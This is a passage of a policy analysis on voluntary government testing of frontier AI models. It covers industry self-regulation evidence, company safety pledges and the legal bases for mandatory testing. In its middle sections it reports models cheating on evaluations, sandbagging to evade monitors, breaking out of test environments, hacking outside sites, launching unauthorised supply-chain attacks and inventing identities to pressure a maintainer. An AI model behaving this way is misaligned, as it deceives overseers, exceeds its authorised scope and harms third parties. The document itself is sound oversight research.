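|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Firm 1 earns more by staying out if Firm 2 joins (100 rather than 96), but more by joining if Firm 2 stays out (84 rather than 64). There are therefore two stable outcomes, and in each of them one firm joins and makes all the cuts. The industry still meets the target, and both firms are better off than under the tax, but the deep cuts made by one firm would cost less if the two shared them. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so there is a third stable outcome in which neither firm joins.

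In Dawson and Segerson's general model, which allows any number of firms, some firms also join while others free-ride, and the target is still met. That result is less reassuring for AI. One factory can cut extra pollution to make up for another, but officials learn very little about a rival's model from a month of testing Northfield's. If the purpose is to find every model that can break into a power company and only four of five developers cooperate, testing those four developers' models won't show whether the fifth's can do it.

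Whether a company benefits from holding out depends on how Congress would react to a gap. If Congress would accept cooperation from four companies out of five, the fifth company's p is close to zero. A stricter threat, under which a single refusal may bring a law for everyone, prevents free-riding but makes each company depend on the others. Suppose that one or more refusals would create a 0.3 chance of a law, and that Northfield thinks each of four other developers is 90% likely to cooperate. The chance that all four do is about 0.66. Northfield's refusal affects the chance of a law only in that case, so its p is 0.3 × 0.66, or slightly under the 0.2 it needs to cooperate. If it thought each of the others was 95% likely to cooperate, its p would be 0.24 and it would cooperate. A common request can therefore help with holdouts as well as with races, by making each company more confident that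 the others will cooperate.

Companies that cooperate may also lobby for a law if a competitor refuses testing. They already bear most of the burden a mandate would impose, so a law would mainly affect the holdout. Such lobbying would raise p for the holdout.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have checked parts of this reasoning on polluters, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their results distinguish whether a company joins from whether it then behaves differently, while the condition combines the two.

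The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. The association required its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies chose their own targets and graded themselves, and no outsider had to check.

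*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members, although this result lost statistical significance once the study controlled for fixed differences between firms. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit for emissions than that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only the total could have presented the programme as a success.

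A later, more critical study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. It used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that members choose to join.

Yet the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller improvement contrasts with the pollution result. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so companies have a more selfish reason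 to follow shared advice about accidents. AI developers may likewise follow good advice on preventing theft of their models more readily than advice on protecting others, such as hospitals.

### Government programmes, with and without a threat

The EPA's 33/50 programme was closer to what CAISI does, since the government asked companies to take part. It began in 1991 and aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA wrote to the chief executives of roughly 8,100 companies in stages, starting with the 600 largest polluters. About 1,300 signed up, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. Companies faced no penalty for declining or dropping out. The EPA announced that the industry had met the 50% goal a year early.

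Researchers still disagree about how much of this the programme caused. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies. Facilities that had made their own commitment cut emissions no more than could be expected without the programme. Because every parent company in the sample had joined, the comparison would miss any effect on a company as a whole. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used facility-level data and found that participants cut releases significantly faster. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found that participants were 38% more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution at the source. On balance, 33/50 attracted the big polluters cheaply and may have changed some of their habits, but it did much less than the headline total suggests.

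Firms may also have joined because they expected regulators to go easier on them. Innes and Sam (2008) found that this was part of the reason, and that regulators did go easier on participants, although the EPA said they would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention". In the condition, b includes official goodwill, which can be a large part of it for an AI company that sells to the government or worries about what else the government might do to it.

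The most useful evidence on the effect of p comes from metal finishing, an industry of small firms that plate and coat metal parts. The EPA proposed a rule on their wastewater in 1995 and a stricter version in 2001. Meanwhile, it ran a voluntary scheme, the Strategic Goals Program, which offered free audits and technical help. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 participating facilities with 134 others. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 49% across the whole group but by 7% among participants, who had started much cleaner. After allowing for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that the voluntary scheme produced little or no extra reduction over the full period, but some in its later years.

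Greater exposure to the threatened rule, by contrast, was associated with large emissions cuts among both participants and non-participants. This is a correlation, and part of it follows almost automatically from how Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat. They used the share of a plant's emissions that the rule would cover, and a plant that cuts those chemicals usually cuts its total as well. Still, the pattern fits a strong effect of p. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, after its own analysis showed that half of the industry's contract shops would close. The threat seems to have worked even though the EPA never carried it out, but regulators can't often repeat this with the same companies.

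### The nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the standard example of successful self-regulation. American utilities set it up in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He based this on a detailed case study, which had no comparison group because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO.

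Rees stressed that INPO had very few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed INPO. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Because INPO's reviews supplemented compulsory federal regulation, they are good evidence that peer review can add to a law, but not that it can replace one.

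### Which features carry over to AI

AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few. CAISI has announced agreements with five companies, and in a group that small everyone notices a refusal. Each company's decision can plausibly affect whether Congress acts, which was hardly true of one chemical firm among 1,500. A bad incident at one developer can also hurt the others, as Bhopal hurt other chemical companies, so each has some stake in how the others behave.

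The comparison with INPO does not hold for competition. A frontier developer might lose customers to a rival while it waits for inspectors, which did not happen to electric utilities in INPO's early decades. This risk is why c can jump from 60 to 100 in the example. Voluntary testing is easiest to organise when there are only a handful of leading companies, but those companies are racing each other, which makes testing expensive for them.

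In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have a coercive threat behind them and impartial evaluation of whether members comply. CAISI and the NSA can supply expert evaluation of models, and the Accord calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not require until 2005, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). But like the early Responsible Care codes, the Accord mostly calls for teams, committees and procedures, which a company can set up without making its models any safer.

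If voluntary testing made no difference to what developers release, outsiders could take years to show it. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because a law required every sizeable plant to publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the industry's voluntary program. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish the results of government tests.

The threat is also less definite than in the earlier cases. The metal finishers could read a draft rule with numbers in it, and the firms in Dawson and Segerson's example knew that missing the target meant a tax. The June 2026 order names no consequence for a developer that stays away. Officials have other powers that might hurt a company that refuses, but p, the probability of a testing mandate, depends on the company's guess about what Congress will do.

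## How voluntary testing has performed so far

A voluntary programme can attract most of the right companies and still change little, as the arguments over the EPA's 33/50 programme show. To judge AI testing fairly, it helps to settle beforehand what would count as working. Five tests seem reasonable:

- Every frontier developer takes part.
- Testers get enough time with a model, and deep enough access to it, to find what a determined attacker would find.
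- Their findings change the model or the terms of its release.
- Someone outside the company and the testing agency can check that this happened.
- The event that triggers a test comes early enough, and covers enough kinds of danger, to catch the risk.

Outside checking is needed to tell how well testing does on the other four points, though it doesn't stop a dangerous model by itself. A failure on any one of those four can let a dangerous model through, so moderate weaknesses in each can combine into a large one. If each point held for 80% of dangerous models, independently of the others, testing would catch only about 41% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

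### How companies kept earlier promises

AI companies made two large sets of voluntary promises before CAISI's 2026 agreements, and researchers have audited both. Government testing was at most a small part of either set, but the audits show how well companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

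Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

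The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. On sharing non-public information with the government, which comes closest to pre-release testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Both earned it through their agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Protection of model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the company scores it reports.)

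These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made audio and images, but it includes points given to companies whose models produce neither. The 53% could therefore underestimate or overestimate what companies did. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried it out.

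Developers made the second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed there and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each signatory promised to publish a framework explaining how it would identify severe risks and respond to them. The deadline was February 10, 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep some part of the promise. METR later counted twelve published frameworks.

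The most detailed scoring of those twelve comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting provisions that already exist.

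On outside testing, no company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test plans, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. The study covers only what the frameworks say, not what companies do. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, and none got more than a C+. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and its panel may well be stricter than others would be.

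| Company | 2023 White House pledge (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
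| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The three scales aren't comparable, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had government testing agreements since 2024, hold the top two places in every column. Testing may have made them more careful, but it is at least as likely that more careful companies sign up first. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that the first seven signatories of the 2023 pledge averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%.

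### Missing reports and weaker promises

Companies have sometimes skipped a safety report or changed the promise behind it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing them. The draft also set limits on dangerous capabilities, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, omitted those limits. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

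Google DeepMind also revised its framework. When deciding whether to release a model, the company can now consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. If several companies do this, each can use the others' models to justify its own releases, and the standard may fall without any company deciding to lower it.

Anthropic made the most significant change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The previous version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. By July the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta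 had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone.

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, as does one that takes time to test when a rival won't wait. Companies may have been realistic to abandon their pledges to pause, and a pledge that nobody would keep has little value anyway. But these pledges were the main link between a bad test result and a fixed consequence. The June 2026 order doesn't set one, so each company now decides how to respond to a bad result after seeing it.

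### Which developers government testers reach

Coverage improved in May 2026, when CAISI went from two agreements to five. Of the five developers that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leading ones, only Meta has no announced agreement. This is a serious gap because, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta is one of the companies whose models got out of a test environment in 2026.

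An agreement with a company also doesn't mean that each of its models gets tested. The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from NIST's May 2026 announcement. The wording suggests that the total includes both pre-release tests and later assessments, and NIST doesn't break it down by developer. CAISI could have evaluated every important model from two companies, or a few models many times.

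Voluntary testing mostly doesn't reach foreign developers' models before release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. But the lead is fairly short. In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

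Even if every American company took part, testing would therefore give defenders only a few months before anyone could download a model with similar skills. That time is still useful because software companies can patch many security holes in it, but a slow review uses up much of the head start it is supposed to create.

### Time and access

Testers seem to have done best at getting access to models. Both CAISI and AISI have tested models with reduced safeguards. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, according to OpenAI (2026).

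It is harder to say whether testers get enough time. AI agents generally become better hackers when testers let them run longer and generate more text, which costs money. AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changes how capable a model appears and how hard a task it can complete. A quick test can therefore understate the danger from an attacker with a larger budget. Because the 2026 agreements are secret, outsiders don't know how many days CAISI usually gets or how much computing it can afford.

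The models also make testing harder. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, with models reaching the answer by a route the testers hadn't intended. If testers miss this, they overestimate the model's skill. They can also underestimate it if the model sandbags, or deliberately scores below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that the model could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, which rely largely on the model's written reasoning.

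OpenAI got this result by asking for it, so it isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But a model has to suspect that it is being tested before it can behave differently, and some models can work that out. An agent that AISI ran in an isolated environment identified the institute and one of its staff. Testing a model that knows who is testing it may take longer than the month that was enough for a 2024 model.

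### What changed after a test

The American and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. The British institute, AISI, has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

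In September 2025 AISI described continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. The UK government says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their models' protections, and NIST says its agreements support voluntary product improvements. According to the UK government, AISI's trends report, based on two years of testing, found that safeguards were improving, although every system it tested still had weaknesses.

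These are general claims from agencies with an interest in showing that their work matters, but they are believable. A developer that learns about a hole in its safeguards can usually patch it without delaying a launch, and it benefits from doing so, which gives it a reason to take part. Outsiders can't tell from either agency's published totals how many evaluations led to a repair, or whether any led a company to postpone a model.

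OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test that stopped a release. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

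This shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of a test result, even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence for government testing, because the problems emerged in OpenAI's internal tests, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI also probably lost less by canceling than it seems, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and already had a strong new model on sale. A company that had fallen behind its rivals might have accepted worse test results.

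The events of August show how much voluntary testing depends on each company's decisions. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just insisted its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies' models had recently broken out of test environments. Either decision may have been right, but there was no agreed standard, so each company judged for itself whether its precautions were enough.

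Government testers can help by disputing a developer's account of its model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

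Both findings can be correct, since a model may behave better on ordinary coding work and worse in a particular kind of hacking exercise. The difference is a good reason to have a second tester with its own methods. But AISI published its finding 25 days after the launch, when customers were already using the model.

### Checking the results from outside

Very little of the American testing record is public, and the framework under the June order remains unpublished. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May, the administration didn't disclose what controls, if any, it would impose after a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted more process around it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety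 in public view.

The record of Britain's AISI suggests that voluntary testing doesn't have to be this secretive. AISI also relies on cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it has published unflattering findings about their models and an account of a serious failure in one of its own tests. It still chooses what to release, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out, but they can compare the findings it publishes with a developer's claims, as with GPT-6 Astra.

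Publication alone wouldn't show whether testing reduces harm, because researchers can't observe the same companies in the same year without government testers. The closest thing to an experiment is that the companies joined at different times, OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and the other three in May 2026. Researchers could check whether safeguards improved faster at each company after it joined, but this would be weak evidence because there are only five companies, they all volunteered, and much else changed in 2026.

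Incident counts are a poor measure of how well voluntary testing works. A company with better monitoring finds more break-ins by its own models, so it can appear less safe than a company that doesn't monitor. If a model causes no harm after testing, the testers may have prevented it, or the model may have been harmless anyway.

CAISI could reduce the uncertainty without helping attackers by publishing how many models it tested before release, how long it typically had access, and how many evaluations led to a change. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies that sign pledges report after six months on what they did to carry out each commitment. They particularly want companies to identify what they would not have done without the pledge.

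### Dangers that begin before release

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named. Seetharaman reported that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. OpenAI said it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28.

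A check tied to public release could easily have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing. A company may also never plan to release some of the models it uses internally, and for those models the review under the June order would never begin.

The four intrusions Anthropic disclosed and Meta's incident also happened during tests. In July the security firm Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real web address. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

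AISI's accident came from a more deliberate choice to give agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. In the exercise, which began on July 25, the institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack but didn't specify what they could do on the open internet. IT Brief UK reported that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

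In one case an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI urged caution in interpreting the episode. The conditions were unusual, with weakened safeguards and a task that called for hacking. But testers need those conditions to measure what a model can do, so improving the tests can also make them more dangerous.

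A model can do damage inside a company well before customers have it. It may have access to software tools during training. Employees may then use it as an agent, with access to the company's code and passwords, and a thief could steal it at any point. If Northfield's staff start using their new model 90 days before the company approaches the government, they will have been using it for 100 days by day 10 of the earlier schedule, when the NSA's director finds that the model is covered. The official review therefore comes late in that period, after many of the internal risks have arisen.

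An advantage of using release as the trigger for testing is that everyone can see it. Only the company can see an internal milestone, such as the first day employees use a model, so officials would have to rely on the company's reports or get inspectors inside. Release is also when millions of strangers can start trying to misuse a model. Testing at release is useful, but models should also be tested earlier.

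The order's focus on hacking is another weakness. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have crossed the classified threshold, given how capable its predecessor was. But OpenAI shelved it for deception and exceeding its instructions, and the order doesn't direct testers to look for either. A model with the same faults but modest hacking skills would fall outside the order.

OpenAI has since moved its own check earlier, so GPT-6 Astra and similar models must now pass an evaluation of their behaviour before employees can use them. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that the company assess such risks before broad internal use. The new requirement is probably the most useful change to come out of the summer's incidents, but it is a company policy, and OpenAI can revise it as Anthropic revised its commitment to pause. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks that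 cover internal use, and some bills in Congress would also apply to models before release.

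## What a president can order without Congress, and what courts can review

A president who found voluntary testing too weak could sign a stricter order at any time, such as one barring companies from releasing a covered frontier model until the government had tested it for 30 days. Like any executive order, it would bind Northfield only if the Constitution or a statute gave the president the power to issue it. The June 2026 order didn't raise this question because it disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a later order could.

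### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

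Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject.

| What Congress has done | The president's position | A testing order that might fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | Strongest: the president's own powers plus those Congress has delegated | Testing as a condition of an export license or a government contract |
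| Neither authorised nor ruled out the action | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | Testing of every frontier model before release, with no statute behind it |
| Shown that it wants something else | Weakest, at its "lowest ebb" | The same order after Congress had passed a law making testing voluntary |

A testing mandate with no statute behind it would probably fall in the zone of twilight, where it would be hard to defend because the president's own constitutional powers mainly concern the armed forces, foreign relations and the running of the executive branch. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though he argued that soldiers in Korea needed the steel.

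Opponents could also argue that the mandate belongs in the weakest category. In a law passed at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to write a "voluntary" framework for managing AI risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress also has bills before it that would require evaluation before release, and it has not passed them. In the steel case, Congress had considered and rejected a presidential seizure power in 1947. The evidence on AI is weaker because a law about one voluntary document isn't a decision about testing, and most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits.

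An administration would therefore look for a statute that could put its order in the strongest category.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. Section 705, which is less well known but more useful here, lets the president demand reports from any person and inspect their records, "premises or property", as far as is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying what American industry can supply for national defense.

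The 2023 order relied on the Act to require developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report the training run, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own safety tests. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Republicans and industry considered this an overreach at the time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump rescinded the order before the department finished the rule and before any court had decided whether the Act supported the reporting requirement.

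That duty only required companies to report, and they did the testing themselves. To justify government tests, officials could argue that a model is property and that running it is a way to inspect it. The argument is plausible, but no court has considered it. The government may also need to examine Northfield's model to learn what it could do for the military, but nothing in Section 705 requires Northfield to delay the model's release during that examination.

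The power to allocate materials under the Defense Production Act comes closer to a release ban. But before using it to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Scarcity would be hard to show for an AI model, because a company can serve the same model to millions of people. The Act is also a weak basis for a permanent system, because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

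The Trump administration has considered using the Act more forcefully. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department might invoke it to make the company supply Claude without usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth took a different action instead, and Axios reported that the president had still not invoked the Act by July.

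### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president prohibit exports of goods, software and technology, whereas the Defense Production Act gives the president little power to prohibit anything. The Commerce Department can require a license for an export, attach conditions to the license or refuse it, and willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. "Export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

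In AI, officials have used these powers mostly to restrict sales of advanced chips. A rule from January 2025 extended them to the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

Suppose the department tells Northfield that it needs a license before any foreign national can use its new model, and that the license will be granted only after CAISI has tested the model. Northfield could still legally release the model to Americans, but it would have to check every user's status and probably keep many of its own engineers away from the model. Most companies would take the test. This makes export control the strongest power a president has over the release of a model, even though the Act doesn't mention pre-release testing.

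The main legal weakness of relying on export rules is that using a model remotely may not be an export. When a customer in Paris types a question into Northfield's website, the weights stay on Northfield's servers. In older advice on cloud computing, the Commerce Department generally did not treat remote use of software as an export. The department could change this position, but Northfield could cite the old advice in court. Export rules also mostly exempt software that its maker has already published, so they work poorly for open models that anyone can already download. Under the Act's statement of policy, the government should restrict exports only as far as necessary for national security and foreign policy.

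### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader in some ways. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. President Trump used the act in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The 2023 order built on this by directing the Commerce Department to make those companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but did not complete it under President Biden.

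In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority also reasoned that a president needs clear authority from Congress to claim a power of such economic importance.

The ruling leaves room for an order about AI. The statute includes the words "prevent or prohibit" but doesn't mention tariffs, so a ban on foreign access to a dangerous model would fit it better than a tariff does. A system for testing every American model launch would be harder to defend, because it would have the features that worried those three justices. It would be new, it would cover a huge industry, and Congress never mentioned it.

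Officials would also find it hard to establish the foreign connection for a model that an American company sells to Americans. They could cite foreign hackers, as presidents have done since 2015 to declare cyber emergencies. But the Act exempts "information or informational materials" from its trade restrictions. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. A developer would probably argue that a chatbot's answers are information too.

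### Government purchasing

The government takes the least legal risk when it requires testing as a condition of buying a model. Federal law lets the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and any agency can decline to buy an untested model.

The Defense Department already tests AI models before approving them for its systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model Anthropic offers, without Anthropic's supervision. Officials can also change contract terms quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring every AI contract to allow "any lawful use".

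But purchasing rules reach only companies that want to sell to the government, and they are easiest to justify when they concern the product being sold. A president could try to go further by refusing to buy anything from a developer that hadn't submitted all its models for testing, including those it sells only to the public. The Biden administration tried something similar when it required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Three appeals courts ruled against the requirement, largely because they thought it had too little to do with efficient purchasing, although a fourth accepted it. Northfield could raise the same objection to a demand for tests on a model no agency was buying.

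### Would courts strike down a permit system?

The legal publication Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system in June 2026 without a new law or an existing statute, and the order invoked neither. According to the article, courts would immediately block a permit process without a plausible statutory basis. Even a Supreme Court majority friendly to President Trump would hesitate to approve a new system for such a large industry if he couldn't offer an arguable legal ground for it.

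*Youngstown* and the tariff case both support this argument. In the tariff case, two of the president's own appointees joined the majority against one of his central policies, even though the government could cite a statute containing the word "regulate." A licensing order with no statute behind it would be harder to defend.

However, the argument depends on the words "plausible" and "arguable", and government lawyers would cite a statute. Their best case would combine the laws above. They could argue that releasing a model on the open internet is an export because foreigners will use it immediately, that the Act expressly allows licenses, and that testing is a sensible condition for one. They could cite the Defense Production Act to get access to the model while the license is pending. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and under this argument the president would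 at least be using a licensing power that Congress created.

This would probably be enough to uphold a license for one unusually capable model, particularly if officials had evidence of the danger. It is a much less convincing basis for a permit system that covers every frontier release. That system would have to cover launches limited to Americans, where the export theory is weakest, and models already published for download. A court that accepted such a system would turn a law about foreign trade into a general law about AI safety. Just Security is therefore probably right about a comprehensive system. Its argument is less reassuring for a single company, because the government can do a good deal to one developer by using a statute that Congress wrote for something else.

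### Why companies seldom sue over a request

Courts decide specific disputes rather than general questions of government policy, so Northfield would need to show that officials had harmed it. To sue under the ordinary law on agencies, it would also need to challenge a "final" action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. If Northfield hands over its model under a voluntary framework, it has agreed to the delay. It also can't sue to enforce the 30-day limit, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

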